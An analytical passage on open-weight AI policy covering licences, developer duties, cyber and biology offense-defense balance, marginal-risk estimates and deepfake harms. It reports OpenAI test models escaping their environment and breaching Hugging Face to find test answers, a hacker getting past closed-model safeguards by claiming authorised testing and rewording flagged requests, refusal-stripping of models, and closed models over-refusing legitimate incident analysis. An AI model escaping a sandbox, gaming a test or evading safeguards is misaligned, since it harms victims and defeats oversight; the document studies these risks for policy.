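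Nearly all the models had a model card, a page describing the model. Three-quarters of the 500 had some safety information, but only 21.2 per cent cited an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4 per cent came with a permissive open-source licence, which allows almost any use. These figures count models, not developers, so a company with many popular models has a large effect on them. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

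Meta includes its usage policy in the Llama licence, while Google publishes the policy for its Gemma models separately and refers to it in the model cards. These rules can get lost when people modify a model and upload it again, especially if the new model card leaves them out, so later users may never learn what the original developer prohibited.

Even a user who has seen the rules may not be bound by them. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to agree. A permissive licence may also override a separate policy, because the licence gives the user broad rights. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since copyright normally requires a human author. If the weights aren't protected, a developer may have no copyright to enforce through its licence.

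The practical obstacle is larger than the legal ones. xAI could sue the man in South Carolina because he had accounts on its service and it could see what he had asked Grok to do. If he had run an open model at home, its developer would probably never have known he was using it.

Written rules won't stop someone who already intends to commit a crime, but they still have some effect on businesses, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. They also give a hosting site a clear reason to remove a model. Chae and colleagues want developers to write the use policy into the licence and hosting sites to make people acknowledge it before they download the model. They don't expect most enforcement to come through lawsuits.

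### What the law can ask of a developer

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't keep refusals in place, monitor how people use the model at home or recall the model if it is dangerous. It makes no sense to require these things, and a developer that promises them in its safety documents is misleading people.

The law can require reasonable precautions before release, and cheap ones may be worthwhile even if most attackers get round them. In the earlier worked example, a $1 million safeguard that could prevent $4 million of harm stopped being worth its cost once more than three in four attackers removed it. A filter that could prevent the same harm for $100,000 would be worth its cost unless more than 39 in 40 attackers removed it. Any useful knowledge that the model loses also counts against a filter, which is a good reason to filter narrowly. On the present evidence, the case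 for requiring a filter is strongest for the biology of dangerous viruses and weak for cybersecurity.

A developer can also publish an account of what it filtered. If tests without safeguards show that its model is dangerous, and no available safeguard would last, the developer is responsible for deciding to release it and can't defend itself by pointing to refusals it knew people would remove.

Closed models aren't secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. But the developer of a closed model still controls access to it, so the law can require the developer to monitor for misuse and respond to it for as long as it offers the model. A company that runs an open model for customers on its own servers should have similar duties, even if it didn't train the model.

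## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Users can strip most safeguards from an open-weight model, so publishing one gives attackers and defenders much the same tool. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter expect defenders to gain more, but Amodei doubts this. An attack on Hugging Face earlier that month shows how an open model can help a defender, though the incident supports the letter less than some people thought at the time.

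### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and they were looking for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the defence. The company already used language models to pick out real threats from its security alerts, and this system noticed the attack. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. It had taken thousands of actions, some of them decoys, and the log contained more than 17,000 events. The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events and list every password or access key the intruder had touched.

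Hugging Face's team first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models through the developers' APIs. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

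Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline of the intrusion. According to this timeline, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and deciphered most of the intruder's encrypted commands with the help of open models, mainly GLM-5.2. The only customer content the intruder read was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

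### What the case shows

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that these models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", and that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails. David Sacks wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones handle. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported both remarks on 20 July.

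The next day OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They were closed models, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. Until then, Hugging Face had thought that the attacker might be using an unrestricted open model or a closed one that someone had tricked. The breach is therefore good evidence that an open model can help a defender, but it is not evidence of how much open models help attackers, which the letter's comparison also requires.

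GLM-5.2 was also much worse at hacking than the best closed models, but it was good enough to read their logs. A rule restricting only more capable models would still have let Hugging Face use it. Hugging Face doesn't mention removing any refusals from GLM-5.2, so an ordinary open release seems to have been enough.

Some of the repairs had little to do with AI. The intruder had spread through several systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. It also fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in and replaced the stolen credentials.

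Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It adds that the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This conclusion is more modest than Sacks's or that of Ng, who took the refusals as a reason to put less effort into "safe" models.

### Verified access to closed models

Hugging Face might have got the same help from a closed model if it had applied for access in advance. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published two months before the breach, describes a programme in which OpenAI checks security workers' identities and the model then refuses fewer of their requests. The programme covers malware analysis, which is close to what Hugging Face needed, but still blocks requests to steal credentials or break into other people's systems. OpenAI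 added Hugging Face to the programme only after the breach. Anthropic had a similar programme in July.

Approval for verified access can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's newsletter, reports that Claude refused when the researcher asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code. The researcher applied at noon, was approved at 3.27 pm, and then got a full answer to the same question. This is one person's experience, and the researcher could show Anthropic published work on the worm.

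By October, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications to its *Cyber Verification Program* for defensive work within two days, and it accepted individuals as well as companies. Two days is a long time to wait during an intrusion, so a company would need to apply beforehand. But using an open model also takes preparation, because the company has to get suitable machines and test the model on them. One reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a much smaller model would do for companies without Hugging Face's hardware. Verified access may be easier for many of those companies to arrange.

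Verified access fixes most of the problem with refusals, but it would have given Hugging Face less confidentiality and independence than GLM-5.2 did. Anthropic warns that its safeguards will still sometimes block approved work by mistake. It also generally requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data, so the attack logs, including the stolen credentials, would have left Hugging Face. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees misuse, and the export order in June showed that a government can interrupt access too.

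### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test.

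The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how an unfamiliar one behaves. A data analyst could do some of them, while the eight hardest usually require at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, which put it four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

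The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

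The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

AISI acknowledges that nobody was defending the simulated network and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it couldn't keep track of such a long job. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

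Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit them, but it never used one to run code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

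Open models have improved a lot since then, but so have closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, says the gap between them has broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with better security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

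The best closed models can now break into harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no vulnerabilities planted by the testers. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models continue to lag closed ones by the same amount of time, an open model could do this by about the middle of 2027.

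### What a head start is worth

The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they repair their systems before it ends. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, and an open model that can find the same flaw comes out in June. The software's maker might write a fix in a week. A hospital that installs the fix by March is safe from that flaw when the open model arrives, but one that updates once a year may not be.

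*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI will find flaws faster and shorten the time it takes to write fixes. But fixes often take much longer to install than to write, partly because organisations need to check that they won't break something else. The paper therefore argues that AI could help defenders more by speeding up those checks. An open model may be useful for this, since a hospital, for example, could run it privately.

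Publishing a fix can also shorten defenders' head start. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and a model that could never have found the flaw by itself may be able to exploit it once they point it to the changed code.

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with limited skills who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Safeguards on closed models barely slowed him down, even though they blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

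Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Uren concludes that models often lack the context to recognise misuse, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wrote in June that governments should prepare, mainly by improving security, for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. By November anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though they could not necessarily run it on a desktop.

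He is probably right that governments should put more effort into security, but his example doesn't show that restrictions can't work. The closed developers could have checked whether the hacker was authorised, but they took his word for it. Verified access would require evidence of who he is. The developer of an open model can't make that check after release.

### Whether attackers gain more from AI

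Many people think attackers have a built-in advantage. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, while a defender has to stop every attempt. AI models make mistakes, and these matter far more to a defender who relies on a model to catch every intruder than to an attacker who can try again.

Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones shows how much repeated attempts can matter. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others. An attacker who can make ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once. If the defender notices the attacker and shuts them out after two attempts, the chance is only 19 per cent. Ten runs are too few to measure the true success rate, but the calculation shows why the lack of working alarms on AISI's network is a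 serious limitation.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) concludes that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage. It reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked opponents' systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if the agent kept its system running, the rates of successful defence and successful break-in were not significantly different.

That conclusion is fair but narrow. A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small. Both sides in the contest also worked under the same rules and with similar tools, whereas a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff is not evenly matched with a criminal gang that attacks it.

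### What happens as both sides improve

An advantage for attackers need not last. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment in some kinds of conflict helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If both search at random, each flaw the attacker finds has a (*N* − *D*)/*N* chance of still being open, so the attacker can expect *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws.

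When the attacker and the defender each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once both find nearly all of them, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. The table shows this for a program with 100 flaws. The last column also assumes that users install only half of the fixes, to account for slow patching, which the basic model leaves out.

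| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If users install every fix, the balance starts to shift towards defenders once each side finds more than half of the flaws, but it never does if users install only half the fixes, however good the defenders' models become. Slow patching can therefore cancel the long-run benefit of better tools, as well as waste the time defenders have before open models catch up with closed ones.

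The table also assumes that both sides improve equally, which may not happen with a new open model. If each side finds 50 flaws and users install every fix, the attacker is left with 25 usable flaws. If the new model lets both sides find 80, the attacker is left with 16. But if only the attacker improves, because the defender already had a closed model that was just as good, the attacker is left with 40. A new open model therefore helps most where defenders had nothing comparable before, as when Hugging Face found that closed models would not do the work.

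Garfinkel and Dafoe mention two complications that matter more now that AI does much of the searching for flaws. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. A software company could run the open models its attackers are likely to use and fix the flaws they find before releasing a program. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Defenders will gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers or code-writing AI models create new ones.

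Defenders are in the best position when they get each new ability first, can find most of the flaws in their software, and can install fixes before attackers get the same ability. A web browser that updates itself comes fairly close to this. The equipment that controls a water utility usually doesn't, because it may be decades old and hard to take offline.

### Biology

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus that could cause a pandemic into a weapon, using widely available materials. He thinks defending against it would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

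*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that cures and vaccines take a long time to develop, that many viruses still have no cure, and that a virus spreads while people work on one. Once someone has written a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas people have to test a vaccine on volunteers, manufacture it and inject it into one person at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, faster than Amodei's "multi-year" suggests, but supplying the world took much longer.

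How much wide access helps attackers is less certain. Amodei worries about what models may become able to do, but offers no measurement. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the practical work is harder than finding the information, an amateur with a model that explains everything perfectly may still be far from able to build a weapon. AISI's measurements don't help because they cover only hacking. In biology, open models could be further behind closed ones or not behind at all.

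AI could also help defenders, for example by designing vaccines faster. But trials and manufacturing took longer than design in the response to Covid-19, and a model can do less to speed them up. Wide access is also less necessary for this work. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, including small organisations that no AI developer has time to check. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, so an AI developer could more easily identify and check them, then give them access to a closed model. Wide access therefore adds less to defence in biology than in cybersecurity.

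Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their model suggests that the balance would shift towards defenders only if they could cover almost every route an attacker might take. A separate vaccine for each virus can't do that if an attacker can choose or design a virus that nobody has prepared for. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and systems that detect outbreaks early might, because they work against many viruses at once. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would also help by making the attacker's practical work harder. All of these take years to put in place, so they protect people only if governments start well before a dangerous model comes out.

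The tests Amodei proposes could show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its people, so a government would also need to assess its own defences.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading a technology widely when it favours defenders and restricting it when it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. If developers can keep the biology of dangerous viruses out of a model, as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers tried to do, they could publish the model and still give defenders a tool like the one Hugging Face used.

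## How much harm less restricted models add

An open model can help an attacker and still add little harm if the attacker could have done the same thing without it. A fraudster who gets a phishing email from a downloaded model might otherwise have written it himself or tricked a closed model into writing it. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the marginal risk is small, restricting the model protects few people and makes it less useful to legitimate users.

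### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of open models, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The table gives the paper's six steps and its answers for two harms as of February 2024.

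| Step | Altered sexual images | Automated searches for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what? | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images | Attackers already had automated tools |
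| Existing defences | Websites take down known images | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | Considerable: non-experts can make images of a specific person | Low: no known case of attackers succeeding this way |
| Ease of new defences | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, because defenders can use the same models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing existing models, however safe new ones are | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools |

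Many studies of AI misuse don't compare models with the tools people already have. Researchers who show that a model can describe a dangerous virus have identified a threat, but they haven't established any added risk unless they also check what a web search finds. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

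The answers about software flaws are out of date, because by July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a whole company network. The steps are still useful, but someone has to repeat them as models improve.

The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. It adds little harm if criminals can easily trick a closed model into doing the same job, but it may add a lot compared with a world that has no such models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for either comparison, so two people can use their framework correctly and still disagree about how much harm a model adds.

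### Sexual images and videos

The evidence that open models add harm is strongest for sexual images. People faked them long before 2022, but doing it well took skill and time. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed and said it had filtered sexual material from the training data, blocked celebrities' names and suspended suspicious accounts. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The company had trained the model on web data that included pornography and some child abuse images, and users could easily switch off the model's filter.

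Within months of its release, communities were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to do this on a large scale. The comparison can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the training data, because the two models differed in both.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to depict identifiable people, mostly on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. These figures don't show how many sexual images people made, since some variants had other purposes and someone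 who downloads a variant might make no images or thousands.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes that users had posted on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. People on the board post a photograph and ask more skilled users to undress the person or put them in a sexual scene. A commercial detector attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux, another open model. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open model from Alibaba.

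Open models may account for a smaller share elsewhere than on 4chan. Someone who can get what he wants from an app doesn't need to ask strangers there, so the board probably attracts requests that need someone who runs their own model. Closed models with weak restrictions can also do great harm, as the estimated 3 million Grok images in 11 days show.

On the board, 55.8 per cent of the deepfakes were of people who weren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7 per cent in earlier research, but part of the difference arises because the main site in that research allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. The technology has also changed. Users once needed many clear photographs of a person, which are easiest to find for celebrities, but now they need only one.

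A developer's choices can affect misuse but don't always prevent it. Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate material out of Wan's training data, yet users have retrained the model to produce it. Still, Kamachee and colleagues found large differences among ten open video models. On Civitai and an archive of it, Wan accounted for 41 per cent of search results for ordinary variants and 62 per cent of those for sexual ones. Mochi 1, another open model, accounted for 14 per cent of the ordinary results and less than 1 per cent of the sexual ones. The researchers argue that safeguards are worth having even if they only make misuse harder, because they still reduce it.

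### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, looks for child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. But the total rose by only 14 per cent, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The analysts say they have seen offenders move from still images to video.

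The IWF thinks the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in AI-generated abuse videos, but says its counts depend on where its analysts look. AI-generated material is still a "comparatively small" part of all the abuse imagery they deal with, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026).

The American figures are much larger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. About 1.1 million of these came from Amazon and contained nothing police could act on. According to Stanford CIS, Amazon had found known images of real victims while scanning its AI training data, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

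NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse imagery. Only about 7,000 of these involved users whom companies had found to have made or possessed such imagery. Most of the rest concerned people who had uploaded an existing abuse file to an AI service.

Companies sent more than 99 per cent of the reports the center received in 2025, and a company can report only what it sees on its own service. Images that someone makes at home with an open model will usually be reported only if that person shares them online, so we can learn very little about open models from the center's figures. Bengio and colleagues provide more useful evidence. They found that modified open models are the most common tools for making this material, though their finding doesn't show how many offenders would have used another tool if these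 models had been unavailable.

### Cybercrime

Many of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google saw a group with suspected links to China use its Gemini model at several stages of a hacking campaign, for example to research targets. Criminals have also sold access to Xanthorox, a service they advertised as an independent model. Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

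Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. Other things may have contributed to the increase. DeepSeek's models are open, but hackers can also use them through the company's own service, so an attack that involved DeepSeek didn't necessarily depend on open weights.

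According to a Lawfare assessment from before Kimi K3 came out, open models sped up expert hackers but couldn't run a whole campaign on request. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* listed improved open models among the reasons more criminals were adopting AI.

Attacks with AI are now common. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* that hackers in one recent campaign stole more than 50,000 access keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes another attack, in which an intruder at an internet provider planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes. Such cases are evidence about open models only if investigators can establish which model the attacker used.

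Published cases probably understate the role of open models. Google can see and report misuse of Gemini, but victims often can't tell which model a hacker ran on his own machine.

The closed-model cases still help in estimating the marginal risk of open models, because they show what criminals could do without such models. As long as a hacker can get the help he wants from a closed model by rewording a few requests, an equally capable open model adds little risk. If closed developers get better at stopping him, the same open model will add more.

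### Biology

To measure how much models add to the risk of a biological attack, researchers can compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Counting incidents isn't enough, because one successful attack could be a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave people no significant advantage in getting the information needed for such an attack.

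Those results apply to much weaker models than today's. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. That does not show that the models could give such help. But the new protections included monitoring, which the developer of an equally capable open model could not provide.

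Even a good comparison in which participants only write plans or answer questions can't show whether they could grow a virus in a laboratory. A study of laboratory work would be more informative, but researchers can safely run one only with harmless organisms, and they would have to repeat it as models improved.

### Use that nobody can observe

The evidence on private use of unrestricted models is mostly anecdotal. NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public, describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic, the program that removes refusals, to a user who wanted help making scam calls. Neither anecdote shows that anyone carried out an attack, or that a search engine would have been less useful.

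Casper and colleagues point out that this lack of information makes it harder to weigh the costs and benefits of open models. The lack matters more for some harms than for others. Deepfakes often circulate, so researchers can collect them and estimate which model made them. Hacking victims usually discover the attack eventually. But someone who tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help and fails may leave no trace. The absence of a known attack is therefore good evidence that nobody has yet succeeded on a large scale, but weak evidence about whether anyone has come close.

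### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before a developer releases a model's weights and loses the ability to monitor their use, it can test what the most capable users might achieve with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

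They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, until it refused almost none. To make it better at biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some that required finding mistakes another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

For biology, they then compared the retrained model with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For hacking, they compared the retrained model only with o3.

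- In biology, the retrained model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and lost on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests another came close.
- On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.
- In hacking, it never beat o3, and the extra training barely helped. Without hints, neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks.

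OpenAI concluded that releasing the gpt-oss models might add slightly to biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High capability level. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the method.

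The study could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more data or better tools might have made gpt-oss more capable. The study also relied on test scores, which don't show how far a novice would get with the model's help.

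The comparison was soon out of date. Less than a year after gpt-oss failed all five simulated attacks, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack in a different test. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro still did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If OpenAI repeated its study now with K3.1 Pro as the comparison, a model far better at hacking than gpt-oss could appear to add almost nothing.

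### When small additions add up

Tse and colleagues' warning that small risks can add up is also an objection to judging models by their marginal risk. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the expected harm from the open models already available. If twelve developers in turn each add 10 per cent, expected harm will more than triple (1.1<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.1), although every release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

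The rule also favours developers who wait for someone else to release a model first, because once a careless company has published a dangerous model, every equally dangerous model after it adds very little harm.

A developer could reply that it should be held responsible only for the harm its own release adds. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, attackers could still have downloaded DeepSeek R1. That is a fair reply from one company making one decision, but a government makes rules for many developers, so it has to consider the total effect of all the releases it allows.

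Another reply is that regulators could keep the framework but compare every new model with the tools available on one fixed date, so that earlier releases no longer made later ones look harmless. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this, since they accept comparisons with situations other than the present one. Regulators could also set an absolute limit that no open model may exceed.

Supporters of open models can also point out that defences improve between releases, so harm need not rise as much as models' capabilities. This argument works for software that updates itself quickly, but less well for photographs, which victims can do little to protect.

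### When a release cannot be undone

Any estimate of marginal risk may be wrong, and a developer can't recall open weights if it is. Suppose a model brings $10 million of benefits a year, with a 90 per cent chance of doing $4 million of harm a year and a 10 per cent chance of doing $80 million. The expected harm is $11.6 million a year, which exceeds the benefits by $1.6 million.

If the developer publishes the weights, the expected loss over five years is $8 million. If it instead offers the model as a closed service and can tell after one year which estimate was right, it can withdraw the model if the harm is high, and otherwise gain $6 million in each of the remaining four years. The expected result is then a gain of $20 million (−1.6 + 0.9 × 24). The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's ability to withdraw it.

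Image generators can stay in use for years after their release. Cui and colleagues found links on the 4chan board to thousands of modified models, including 1,451 that their makers described as sexual. Nearly all of the sexual ones were on a single archive site, where people could still download them, although 63 per cent of those archived had been deleted from their original host at least once. Stable Diffusion first came out in 2022, and its family of models was still the largest source of synthetic images on the board in 2026.

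Waiting also has drawbacks. If the model in the example is an open medical model that hospitals need to run privately, they may be unable to use it during a year of closed service. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of not releasing. A trial year may also teach the developer less than the example assumes, because it can't learn from a monitored service what people would do after removing the safeguards at home.

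Very large models are also easier to contain after release, since cloud companies could refuse to run one that proved dangerous, as MacCarthy proposes. That protection will weaken as computers get cheaper and smaller models improve.

How much caution is justified depends on how bad the worst case is and how soon anyone would notice it. Phishing emails do limited damage and are noticed within days, so the inability to recall a released model is a weak reason to withhold one that writes them. It is a much stronger reason to withhold a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because that model might seem harmless for years and then cause a disaster. Developers of image generators that easily produce sexual pictures of real people no longer need to guess what happens after release, because they have four years of evidence.

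## Whether users can carry the responsibility

Jane Doe 4's stepfather knew what he was doing, but he died before a court could try him. Making users responsible can fail like this even when everyone agrees that the user is to blame. It works well only if four things are true:

- The user understands the risk.
- The user controls what happens.
- Someone can find the user afterwards.
- A court or regulator can make the user answer for the harm, for example by paying for it or going to prison.

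It is unfair to blame users who lack understanding or control. Blaming users may be fair when nobody can find them or hold them accountable, but it does little for the victim and won't discourage the next user much.

### Licensed professionals

A doctor who asks a model which drug to prescribe comes close to meeting all four conditions. She has the training to recognise a bad answer, and she can ignore it. Her name is in the patient's records, and she usually has malpractice insurance and a licence that can be revoked.

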